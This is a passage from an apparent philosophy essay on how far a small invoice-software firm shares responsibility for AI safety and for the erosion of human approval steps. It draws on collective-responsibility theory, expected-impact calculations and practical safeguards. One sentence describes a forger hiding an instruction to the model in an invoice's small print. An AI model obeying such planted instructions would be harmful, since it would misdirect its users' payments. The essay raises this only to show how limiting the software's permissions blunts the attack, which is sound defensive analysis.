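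Young's model fits the structural worry about AI, that many lawful product decisions could together produce an outcome nobody chose. But she was writing about injustice that already existed, while much of the concern about autonomy involves harm that may never happen. It seems reasonable to extend her model to risk when the people at risk have no say, such as a supplier whose bills a customer's software handles. The case for this is weaker when the customer chooses the software with full knowledge and bears the losses.

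### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson named this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was dissatisfied with blaming whoever is at the top and with blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

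Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of them died. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all had some connection to the overdoses. She argued that software makes the problem more common because teams build it from parts that other people wrote and run it on machines that others made.

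Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies insist on owning their software while disclaiming liability for it. She proposed an explicit standard of care for software makers, and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if no one proves fault. She also wanted to separate accountability from compensation, so that paying a victim would not end the inquiry into who should have acted differently.

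Four parties could easily contribute to an overpayment by version 2, and each could truthfully say that the other three played a part. The upstream developer trained the model that misread the decimal point. The invoice firm let small payments go out without anyone checking them, the customer's finance manager raised the limit from £500 to £2,000, and the clerk who might have noticed the error no longer looks.

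The problem of many hands describes how a responsibility that several parties have can disappear in practice. It does not prove that the firm owes anything, but it adds a narrower duty to the case for premise 2, which is to settle in advance who checks what and to keep records that would let someone find out what went wrong. That duty applies whether or not the firm shares a project with anyone, and it is no weaker for a small firm than for a large one.

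### Where the accounts disagree

Kutz and Young would disagree about whether the invoice firm has any responsibility for the industry's direction. Under Kutz's main principle, the firm is responsible only if it has joined a shared project, which an ordinary invoice firm has not done. Young requires only that the firm's actions help sustain the process, as her model is designed for people who have no common purpose and may never meet. Lepora and Goodin take a middle position that doesn't require a shared purpose but does require a wrongdoer.

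The accounts also differ about what the firm should do. A firm that only improved its own product would not meet the responsibility Young describes, because it would leave the structure unchanged. A firm that persuaded its trade association to adopt a common approval rule could meet much of that responsibility, even if its own code was mediocre. Nissenbaum's standard of care, by contrast, applies to the firm's own code, whatever the rest of the industry does.

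The argument is meant to justify work inside the firm. Young best explains how the firm is connected to the industry's direction, but her model leads more naturally to organising with other firms. Nissenbaum's account applies directly to development practice, but mainly because the firm's own product might do harm. The industry's direction justifies work inside the firm only if that work is part of the collective effort. This is plausible, since a firm that has never measured how often clerks catch errors has little to tell a trade association about approval rules.

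### Does everyone owe a share?

If contributing is enough to create a duty, the invoice firm's electricity supplier seems to have one too, because the software would not run without power. The landlord also contributes by renting out the office, and the bank by handling the subscriptions. A duty this broad gives little guidance to any of them, and critics could take that as a sign that premise 2 is false.

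Kutz can easily exclude the electricity supplier, because the supplier does not intend to take part in anything the invoice firm does. Lepora and Goodin have more trouble, because electricity is more central to automated payment than any single invoice product. They must rely on the other factors, such as the supplier's distance from the outcome and its ignorance of what customers do with the power. Young largely accepts the objection. Her model spreads responsibility very widely, and she uses the four parameters to say who should do more.

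A clearer dividing line is whether a contributor controls the feature that creates the risk. The invoice firm decides whether a clerk sees a payment. Its electricity supplier sells the same current for version 1 and version 2, and none of the supplier's ordinary decisions affects what the clerk sees. A power company that contracts to supply a new data centre for training AI models is in a different position from that supplier, because it is making a decision about AI in particular.

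Drawing the line there narrows premise 2 to the claim that people owe a share of the effort when they contribute to a serious, foreseeable risk through choices they control. The firm's payments to its model provider are then weaker grounds for a duty than its approval steps, because it can choose among providers but has no control over what any of them does with the money. Whether such a tiny contribution has any effect is a question for premise 3.

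### What a small firm could foresee

Premise 2 also requires the risk to be foreseeable. A firm with 20 employees has no research department, and when it started selling version 1 it could not have known how far other companies would go in removing human approval. Even specialists disagree about where the trend will lead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

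Ignorance is a good defence against blame here, because Lepora and Goodin require that a contributor knew or should have known, and nobody can be expected to have known what experts still dispute. It works less well against a forward-looking duty. If the firm learns today that its product is part of a worrying trend, the duty can begin today, and its earlier ignorance affects only whether anyone may blame it for version 1.

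The defence also works better for distant effects than for near ones. The firm could not have predicted the state of the industry several years ahead, but it can predict that a clerk who sees three hundred drafts a day will stop reading them. If its software records how long each draft stays on the screen, it may already have evidence of this. It can also predict that a rival's salespeople will mention version 2 to their own product managers. A duty based on foresight is therefore fairly strong for effects on the firm's own customers and immediate market, and weak for long-term effects on human control over AI.

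Ignorance is also partly a choice. Thompson did not accept ignorance as an excuse when an official could reasonably have been expected to know better. Anthropic has published how often its users approve requests without much thought, and a product manager could read the results in an afternoon. The firm can hardly use ignorance of those results as an excuse when it decides to remove an approval step.

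### Five principles for dividing the effort

None of this settles how large the firm's share is. Persson and Hedlund take five principles from the debate over who should do what about climate change and apply them to AI, without ranking them. The table below extends their analysis to two companies of very different sizes.

| Principle | Who takes on more | The invoice firm | A leading laboratory |
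|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Those whose effort achieves most | A small share, mostly for its own approval steps | A very large share, because a change to a model reaches every product built on it |
| Equality | Everyone alike, or whoever can make AI's risks and benefits more equal | The same proportion of its means as anyone else, and a say in decisions | The same proportion, which is a far larger amount |
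| Desert | Those who create risks or potential benefits | A share that grows from version 1 to version 3 | A large share, because it creates more of both |
| Need | Those most vulnerable to AI, or those best able to protect them | Some, since it depends on a supplier it cannot control | Little on account of its own vulnerability, much for protecting others |
| Ability | Those with knowledge, money, control and influence | Little for the model, much for the product | The most on nearly every count |

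The principles of effectiveness, desert and ability all favour giving more responsibility to what Persson and Hedlund call "big" actors, meaning companies, nations and institutions rather than individuals. The invoice firm is therefore big compared with a private citizen. It is tiny compared with a laboratory, but none of the three principles reduces its share of responsibility to nothing.

Persson and Hedlund base desert on creating risks and possible future benefits, rather than on guilt for harm already done, as people usually do. A firm with a clean record can therefore still owe something. On this reading, a firm that protests that version 2 will save its customers thousands of hours has given another reason why it should help guide the technology.

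The equality principle's demands depend on what companies are supposed to share equally. An equal amount of work from every company would be absurd, and Persson and Hedlund do not think absolute equality of responsibility is an option, because the parties are so unequal in money, power and knowledge. An equal proportion is more realistic. If every company gave 5 per cent of its staff time to safety work, the invoice firm would provide one full-time person, and a laboratory with 4,000 employees would provide 200. Even one person may be too much for the invoice firm, which might have only one employee who understands the payment code.

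Need can increase or reduce a party's share of responsibility. In climate ethics, people often use it to excuse poor countries from paying. Persson and Hedlund define need as vulnerability to the effects of AI, and they are wary of excusing the vulnerable, because responsibility and influence go together. A party with no responsibility for AI's direction may soon have no say in it. The same reasoning applies to small firms. If laboratories took full responsibility for safety, they would also decide what counts as safe, and a maker of accounting software would have to accept their decision.

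Ability limits all the other principles, since nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. But Persson and Hedlund point out that ability can grow. If there are independent reasons for a party to take on more, that party may have a duty to learn, and others may have a duty to help. An upstream developer that wants its customers to test their products properly might therefore owe them test tools and information about the model. Persson and Hedlund also consider the reverse claim, that being able to do something means that one ought to do it. They reject it as a general rule, but find it reasonable to a degree when everyone agrees that a task needs doing and the only question is who should do it. Even then, they would weigh the importance of the task against the burden on whoever does it.

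The principles agree better when applied to particular risks than to AI as a whole. If the risk is that a general-purpose model deceives its users, the laboratory has the knowledge, the control and most of the profit, so the firm owes almost nothing beyond reporting what it sees. But the firm's share of responsibility could be quite large for its size when the risk is that accounts departments stop checking payments, because it knows its customers better than any laboratory does and decides when the software prompts them.

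### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues provide the best evidence of how specialists divide responsibility in practice. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymized answers and reasons. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries and considered 24 risks, each rating only those within their own expertise.

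The experts rated how responsible seven types of party were for each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). General-purpose developers received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. People whom AI affects indirectly received 2 to 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

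The invoice firm fits best among specialised developers, which the study defines as entities that create specialised AI systems for specific applications or industries. MIT's *AI Developer (Specialized AI)* gives Aidoc (radiology), Zest AI (credit decisions) and Uptake (predicting when machines will need maintenance) as examples, while its *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the firm might equally be a deployer, a category that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's companion page, says includes anyone who puts AI systems into products for customers. A company that rents its model and sells the result is both a developer and a deployer.

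Saeri and colleagues conclude that primary responsibility should stay with general-purpose developers and governance bodies. Other parties, which would include the makers of narrow tools, should add layers of defence without replacing those two. They also argue that, for the most severe harms, action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small. This supports giving the invoice firm a small share of responsibility, and is a reason to doubt that its share could include much of the responsibility for catastrophic risk.

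In their written comments, the experts disagreed about how much responsibility specialised developers bear. One rated them as primarily responsible, along with general-purpose developers, because both decide on a model's design and default settings. The invoice firm sets its product's defaults but has no influence over the model's design. Another expert, writing about discrimination, observed that specialised developers often inherit the decisions of the platform they build on, and that many simply switch on the bias detection in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and trust that it works. A third compared AI to a knife and thought that users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, since nobody can make a general technology harmless without making it useless. By that reasoning, the invoice firm, which chooses what to use the model for, might owe more than the company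 that made the model.

Of the 24 risks, "competitive dynamics" is one of those most closely related to the concern about the industry's direction. The study defines it as a race among AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and a 7 per cent chance with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

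An invoice firm that competes with other invoice firms is at most on the edge of this race. Another of the 24 risks, loss of human agency, fits its situation better because it includes people handing over key decisions to AI systems. A high rating for specialised developers on competitive dynamics would therefore be more relevant to a company like Zest AI, if it rushed out an untested credit model, than to the gradual disappearance of approval steps.

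### What the ratings can and cannot settle

The experts could have given all seven types of party a 5, so a median of 4 or 5 does not mean a large share of a fixed total. The ratings rank the parties roughly, but they do not show whether the invoice firm owes a tenth or a ten-thousandth of what a laboratory owes.

Each rating also combined obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whose conduct contributes to the harm), because the researchers defined responsibility as all three but asked for one number. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. It is a serious one for small firms, which can be high on one of the three and low on another. A middling score could mean that a firm has a moderate duty (premise 2) and moderate means of fulfilling it (premise 4), or that it has a strong duty and hardly any means.

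The panel also had few people from companies like the invoice firm. Among the experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 9 at frontier AI companies and 30 at other companies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. People who run small software companies might have rated the burden on specialised developers differently, though they would have had a stake in the answer.

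Consulting more experts might not have settled the matter. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about vulnerability, which better evidence could in principle resolve, from disagreement about responsibility, which they consider largely normative. Their example is whether providers of computing power, cloud services and data should answer for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The answer depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, which no experiment can determine.

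These infrastructure providers are also the study's nearest equivalent to the electricity supplier. The paper describes their responsibility as comparatively low in one passage and as moderate to high across many risks in another. One expert could not see how to hold them responsible for anything without sacrificing privacy. Another thought them highly responsible for discrimination, because they control which models and checks are available and at what price. The second expert's reason, control over a particular feature, is also the best reason for treating the invoice firm differently from its electricity supplier.

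Saeri and colleagues see a benefit in spreading responsibility widely, because several parties who each take precautions can catch one another's mistakes. They also see a danger, which they call an "accountability sink", that a responsibility shared by many parties can become one that nobody holds. Thompson and Nissenbaum had earlier called much the same problem "many hands". The danger is greater because competition gives general-purpose developers reasons to cut back on precautions and to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could fail at the same time. Whether the invoice firm must do more when they fail is a question for premise 6.

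If the danger is that small firms absorb responsibility that belongs to others, telling every narrow-tool firm that it shares responsibility for the future of AI could make matters worse. Laboratories could cite the firms' share as a reason to do less, and the firms would have a duty too vague for anyone to check. A duty tied to a specific decision, such as who may raise the limit on payments made without approval, avoids most of this problem.

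People who work on AI often think about responsibility in similarly practical terms. For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed experts at companies, research institutions, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations about who should steer AI in a safe and democratic direction. Their views differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for responsibility, and several thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require. Interviews show only what people believe, and people with influence may have reasons to overstate or understate their own share. But if influence is the right basis, the invoice firm is most responsible for what it influences most, the rules that determine which payments a clerk never sees.

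## Whether one firm's conduct makes a difference

According to premise 3, one firm's conduct matters enough to give it a duty. This is easy to accept for accidents and misuse. If the invoice firm adds a check for misplaced decimal points, it prevents some overpayments, whatever other firms do. The premise is harder to defend when it is applied to the industry's direction. A firm with one product among thousands could keep or drop the approval step with no visible effect on the other products, and a duty to do something that changes nothing seems pointless.

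### Harm that nobody seems to cause

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they leave the victim in severe pain. The torturers then change their method so that each presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although none of these "Harmless Torturers" has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

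Parfit thought each torturer acts just as wrongly under the new method, and he gave two possible explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer causes a great deal of suffering across his thousand victims. The other is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes severe suffering. Parfit believed unnoticeable harm exists, but he preferred the group explanation because it is less controversial. He also imagined a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. That torturer's button has its usual tiny effect, but he is not part of a group. Parfit was inclined to think this torturer acts wrongly too, but he knew many people who disagreed.

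Parfit's groups are looser than the shared projects that Kutz's account of complicity requires. Members need only know that enough others are acting in the same way and that the joint effect is bad. If the move toward autonomy is harmful, an invoice firm that knowingly joins it by dropping its approval step could belong to such a group even if the firms had no common plan. Parfit also limited the corresponding reason to join a group that helps others. If a water cart for thirsty men is already full, someone who arrives with another pint has no reason to pour it in. Likewise, a firm has no reason of this kind to join a safety effort that already has enough members.

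In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) argued that one person's emissions do no harm. His example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which would be just as bad if the car stayed in the garage. He surveyed a range of moral principles and concluded that none shows that individuals must reduce their emissions, though he allowed that it may still be morally better not to take the drive. An invoice firm could similarly argue that the industry will move toward autonomy whether or not version 2 exists, so releasing it does no harm by advancing that shift.

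*What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends this view against several objections. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, replies that large amounts of greenhouse gas consist of small ones. If some minimum amount causes a particular harm, whoever brings the total up to that amount makes the difference.

### The chance of tipping a threshold

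Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, developed this thought into a calculation. His example is a butcher who does not react to each chicken he sells but orders another crate of 25 after every 25 sales. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken. In general:

expected effect = chance of tipping a threshold × size of the effect

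Kagan argued that even Parfit's torturers fit this pattern. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when all of them are on. If someone asks him after each switch is turned on whether he is in pain, his answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel.

The formula applies more easily to norms among firms than to pain, because norms depend on decisions by particular people. At some point, for example, a finance director starts asking every software vendor about approval steps, or an insurer adds a question to its form.

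Suppose that 1,000 firms sell payment software, and that some of them adopt a safety norm requiring a person to approve every payment above a fixed sum. If at least 300 firms adopt the norm, buyers begin to expect it of every firm and it becomes standard, preventing £50 million in mistaken and fraudulent payments. If fewer than 300 adopt it, nothing changes. Adopting it costs the invoice firm £20,000.

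The firm's decision changes the outcome only if exactly 299 of the other 999 firms adopt the norm. If the firm has no idea how many will, it might treat every number from 0 to 999 as equally likely, which makes the chance of exactly 299 1 in 1,000. The expected effect is then £50 million ÷ 1,000, or £50,000, which is more than the cost. The firm will probably make no difference, but on these numbers it should still adopt the norm.

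### Slack in the system

Kagan accepted that the expected effect is zero for a shopper who somehow knows that her purchase will not complete a crate. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued that people often come close to knowing this. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour buys the rest as fuel for his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that buying one shirt won't push sales past that threshold. The expected effect of the purchase is therefore close to zero, although simple averaging would put it at about one extra shirt.

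Budolfson used the term "slack" for this gap between normal sales and the threshold, and argued that real supply chains reliably contain some. A supermarket that expects to throw away a little meat will not change its order because of one customer. The chance of crossing a threshold depends mainly on how far away it is likely to be, and people usually have some evidence about that.

The same point changes the calculation for the safety norm. In the last three rows of the table below, each of the other firms decides independently.

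| What the invoice firm believes about the other 999 firms | Chance that exactly 299 adopt | Expected effect of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | £50,000 |
| Any number from 200 to 399 is equally likely | 1 in 200 | £250,000 |
| Each has a 30 per cent chance of adopting | About 1 in 36 | About £1.4 million |
| Each has a 25 per cent chance of adopting | About 1 in 18,000 | About £2,700 |
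| Each has a 20 per cent chance of adopting | Less than 1 in a trillion | Almost nothing |

A drop from 30 to 25 per cent reduces the expected effect about five-hundredfold, to well below the £20,000 cost. No real firm could know its rivals' intentions so precisely, and the less it knows, the closer its situation is to the first two rows. But if only twelve firms had adopted the norm after four years of campaigning, it would be hard to believe that the next one might be number 300.

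Slack is probably common in this market too. Some buyers never read a vendor's safety policy, and a trade association that meets once a year may not notice one more supporter. But the firm can also influence how many other firms adopt a practice, while a shopper who quietly buys a chicken hardly influences other shoppers. Kagan left such effects out of his calculation, though he thought they could be decisive. If the invoice firm publishes its approval rule and the error rates behind it, and ten other firms copy the rule, the number of adopters rises by eleven. This is a reason to favour safety work that other firms can see and reuse over work that stays inside the company.

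Budolfson thought that cooperation is often required even when a person's chance of making a difference is tiny, and that theories which judge acts only by their consequences cannot explain why. In a separate paper, he defended the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they know to be both costly and futile. That would excuse the firm from spending £20,000 on a norm with no prospects, but not from keeping a payment log that takes an afternoon to set up.

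### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejected an assumption behind this calculation, that an act can help to bring about an outcome only if it might make a difference to it. Her example is someone who votes for Hillary Clinton to keep Donald Trump out of the White House. Such a voter usually does not imagine that one ballot will decide the election, but she still thinks of her vote as a small piece of real progress toward the result. Nefsky thought this view gets something right.

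In her view, some contributions are superfluous and so don't help. A contribution helps if, when it is made, the outcome could still fail partly because too few people contribute and could still come about partly because enough do. If 150 firms have adopted the approval norm and it could still succeed or fail, the invoice firm can help by becoming the 151st, even if the final total is far below or far above 300. If Parliament has already made human approval compulsory from next month, joining the voluntary norm no longer helps to bring about human approval.

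This account gives the firm a reason to act without any estimate of what the other 999 will do, but how strong that reason is remains less clear. When only a handful of firms seem likely to join, the outcome is nearly settled, and one more firm's help is worth little. The reason may therefore be weakest in the same situations where Kagan's formula gives a tiny number.

Nefsky also argued that the resulting duty is imperfect, a term she takes from Kant. A person concerned about climate change must avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but not on every possible occasion. She agreed with Sinnott-Armstrong that one Sunday drive need not be wrong, but rejected his inference that drivers have no duty at all. An imperfect duty would allow the invoice firm an occasional release that did nothing for the wider norm, but not years of releases that each removed an approval step while the firm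 always had a reason to delay its safety work. This flexibility applies only to the firm's influence on the industry, because a supplier who loses money to a careless release has a complaint about that release.

A duty could also rest on complicity, which may not require making a difference. Katz argues that a purchase can contribute to a wrong that would have happened without it. But the invoice firm's best reason to act on the industry's direction is that it may influence other firms while the outcome is undecided.

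### If someone else would do it anyway

Jonathan Glover's paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) distinguishes two arguments for the claim in its title: that my contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else will do it if I don't. Glover answers the first by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, each plainly does harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, although no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. The example doesn't answer the second argument, because a bandit whom another would replace adds nothing to the villagers' loss.

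Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, called this second problem pre-emption, another name for replaceability. He illustrated it with a case that Bernard Williams published in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work but opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, another scientist will take it. Kagan's formula does not help here, because George's acceptance does not raise the chance that the research happens, so its expected effect is zero.

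In Williams's version, the other scientist would pursue the research with more zeal, so George might reduce the harm by accepting. Williams thought the reduction in harm could not settle what George should do, because deciding that way treats his deepest convictions as just one more item in the total. A programmer who objects to building systems that act without approval could refuse to work on version 3 for the same reason, even if the refusal changed nothing.

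For a firm that cares about results, the chance that a rival would take its place is a much stronger argument against abstaining than against taking care. Suppose version 3 would cause £10,000 a year in losses if the firm built it carefully and £30,000 if it built it carelessly. If the firm doesn't build it, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will sell a careless version to the same customers. The expected loss from abstaining is therefore 0.9 × £30,000, or £27,000 a year.

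Without a rival, abstaining would prevent all £30,000 of the harm that a careless version 3 would cause. With a rival, it prevents only £3,000, which removes nine-tenths of the case for abstaining. The case for care is unaffected, because the rival takes over only if the firm withdraws. Building carefully instead of carelessly therefore prevents £20,000 of harm whether or not there is a rival.

On these numbers, abstaining is even worse than building with care, but this depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival were as careful as the firm, abstaining would lead to an expected loss of £9,000, slightly less than the £10,000 from building. A firm that wants to sell version 3 has an incentive to think badly of its rivals' standards, so it should look for evidence of those standards before relying on this argument.

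A firm's care prevents less harm if it drives customers to careless rivals. Venkatesh gave the example of a clothing manufacturer that improves its workers' conditions and then loses its orders to a harsher competitor. Suppose that extra checks reduce the loss from version 3 from £30,000 to £10,000 but make it slower, and 40 per cent of its customers move to a careless rival. The loss is then 0.6 × £10,000 + 0.4 × £30,000, or £18,000. The checks still prevent £12,000 of the original £30,000 loss, but the benefit shrinks as more customers leave.

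### When safety work could backfire

These calculations assume that a careful product only replaces a careless one. It might also win over accounts departments that would otherwise have kept paying invoices by hand, and so spread the use of autonomous software. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue more generally that safety measures for AI can be dangerous.

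They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not save her. It would be irresponsible to give it to her, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from much higher may kill her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
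3. With safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument which concludes that we should not provide safety measures. They treat it as a puzzle for people who find that conclusion repugnant and must therefore decide which premise to reject. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would also work.

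Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse with a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

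Others accept that a failure will come but want to limit its damage, which targets premise 2. Cappelen and colleagues think that the same obstacles would hinder this effort, and that some damage, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Another group points to what people might learn from the first failure, or to the benefits of AI before then. Cappelen and colleagues concede more to this group. If a terrorist plans to attack a village first and is certain to destroy a town and a city later, you should still save the village, even though his first successful attack will then be larger.

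They exempt some safety measures from the argument, such as sterilising surgical instruments and locking one's front door, because these don't obviously make the danger grow over time. Version 1 of the invoice software seems to qualify for the same exemption. Its failures cost money but don't kill thousands of people, and it doesn't become more powerful simply because it keeps working.

The pattern can still occur on a small scale. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes wrong and the limit for automatic payment is £500. The firm then improves its checks until only one in 10,000 goes wrong, so the finance manager raises the limit to £2,000. If every error costs the full limit, the next one will be four times as large, as premises 2 and 3 predict. But the average loss falls from 50p to 20p per payment. For frequent, survivable failures, the total loss matters more than the size of the next one.

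The argument is more worrying when applied to the industry's direction. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary efforts to limit damage only if those efforts encourage faster development of more powerful AI. They also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and develop faster. The automated check in Claude Code is a partial example of safety work that led to more autonomy, because it replaced users' approval. Reliable invoice software could have a similar effect on accounts departments.

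The firm's small size limits the worry that its safety work will hasten a catastrophe. If that work is too small to slow the move toward autonomy, it is probably too small to speed it up much either. A critic cannot easily excuse the firm because its influence is negligible and also warn it about this risk. The objection has more force against a safety standard that hundreds of firms adopt, or against safety work by an upstream developer.

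Withholding safety measures would also be a poor way to slow the trend. A customer whose software pays the wrong supplier is likely to buy from a competitor, and may never go back to paying by hand. Withholding the measures would certainly harm suppliers, and would help only if many guesses about how the public reacts to failures turned out to be right.

The argument is most useful for choosing among safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because they make the climb safer and let a falling climber slow herself down. A strict limit on daily payments works similarly, since it reduces the damage from an error even if customers trust the software more. An accuracy check sold mainly on the promise that clerks can stop reviewing bills is closer to the chalk. The invoice firm could build the check anyway and leave the automatic limit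 at £500 until it has measured how often the software makes mistakes with larger bills.

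## What safety practice in a narrow-tool firm consists of

The invoice firm has to test its software to find out how often it misreads larger bills, and a team of twenty can do that. According to Premise 4, such a firm can also adopt other useful practices. Suppose the firm is preparing to release version 2, which limits payments made without the clerk to £500. Most of the steps it could take have a counterpart in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

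### Listing harms and limiting permissions

The firm begins by listing who version 2 could harm. A customer could pay a bill twice, pay ten times too much or pay a forger. A supplier could wait weeks for money that went to somebody else, even though it didn't choose the software and may not know its customer uses it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what organisations should achieve, recommends estimating how likely and how large each harm is. The estimates can draw on similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders, so the firm could reasonably start by calling a few suppliers.

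The actions the software is allowed to take matter more here than how advanced its model is. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank might record before it deploys a system and again after any material change. The record covers what the system is and isn't for, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. The guidance does not bind banks or their software suppliers, but the invoice firm could fit the same record on one page.

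The firm then decides what version 2 is allowed to do. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend "least privilege", a cybersecurity rule under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. Version 2 only has to read invoices and pay existing suppliers, so the firm can leave adding suppliers and changing their bank details to a person. A forger who hides an instruction to the model in an invoice's small print then gains little, even if the model follows it.

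Narayanan and Kapoor borrow several other ideas from safety engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. For example, version 2 could send the clerk any invoice it cannot read. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure passes a preset limit, such as twice the usual daily total of automatic payments. They also recommend making actions reversible, which the firm could do by holding each payment for a day before sending it. A competent programmer could build all of these without changing the model.

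### Testing the whole product, and testing it again

NIST recommends testing a system under conditions similar to those in which people will use it. For the invoice firm, that means testing the model together with the firm's own code and the clerk's screen, because the code could drop a decimal point even when the model reads the invoice correctly.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool relied on information that would arrive too late to be useful in practice. The invoice firm would repeat this mistake if it tested version 2 on archived invoices that clerks had already corrected.

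The test also needs enough invoices. If version 2 makes five errors in a test of 1,000, the measured rate is 0.5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. A customer with 10,000 invoices a month could therefore see from about 20 to 120 errors a month. A test of 10,000 invoices with 50 errors would narrow the range to roughly 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. Assembling a test that size might take a small firm months, though its customers' past payments could supply much of the data.

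These results apply only to the model the firm tested. NIST's framework includes regular monitoring of third-party models. Its later guidance on generative AI, reproduced by myctrl.tools, adds that developers should reassess a model's risks after connecting it to documents it can search or after fine-tuning, which can change behaviour far outside the specialty. When the upstream developer replaces the model, the invoice firm should therefore rerun the whole test before moving its customers over.

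Suppose the old model made five errors on 1,000 invoices and the new one makes nine on the same set. Chance alone could explain a difference of four, but comparing the results invoice by invoice might show that the new model fixed two of the old errors and introduced six new ones, all on German invoices, which use a comma as the decimal mark. The firm could then send German invoices to the clerk until it corrected the problem.

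### What a clerk's check is worth

A firm that has measured its software's error rate can work out how many more errors would get through if it removed an approval step. For example, if a customer processes 10,000 invoices a month and the error rate is 0.5 per cent, the software makes 50 errors. A clerk who catches 90 per cent of them lets five through. Without the clerk, all 50 would get through.

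Suppose 8,000 of the invoices fall within version 2's £500 limit and average £150, while the other 2,000 average £3,000. Errors are equally common in both groups, and each undetected error costs the customer the full invoice amount.

| What the clerk checks | Errors that get through | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every invoice (version 1) | 5 | £3,600 |
| Invoices above £500 (version 2) | 41 | £9,000 |
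| Nothing | 50 | £36,000 |

The limit protects money well but does little to prevent errors. Version 2 lets through eight times as many errors as version 1, but they cost only two and a half times as much. If the clerk earns £15 an hour and spends a minute on each invoice, version 2 saves £2,000 of the clerk's time a month but adds £5,400 in losses. The customer would have to recover about 63 per cent of those extra losses to break even. These figures exclude the effect on suppliers who have to wait for payment.

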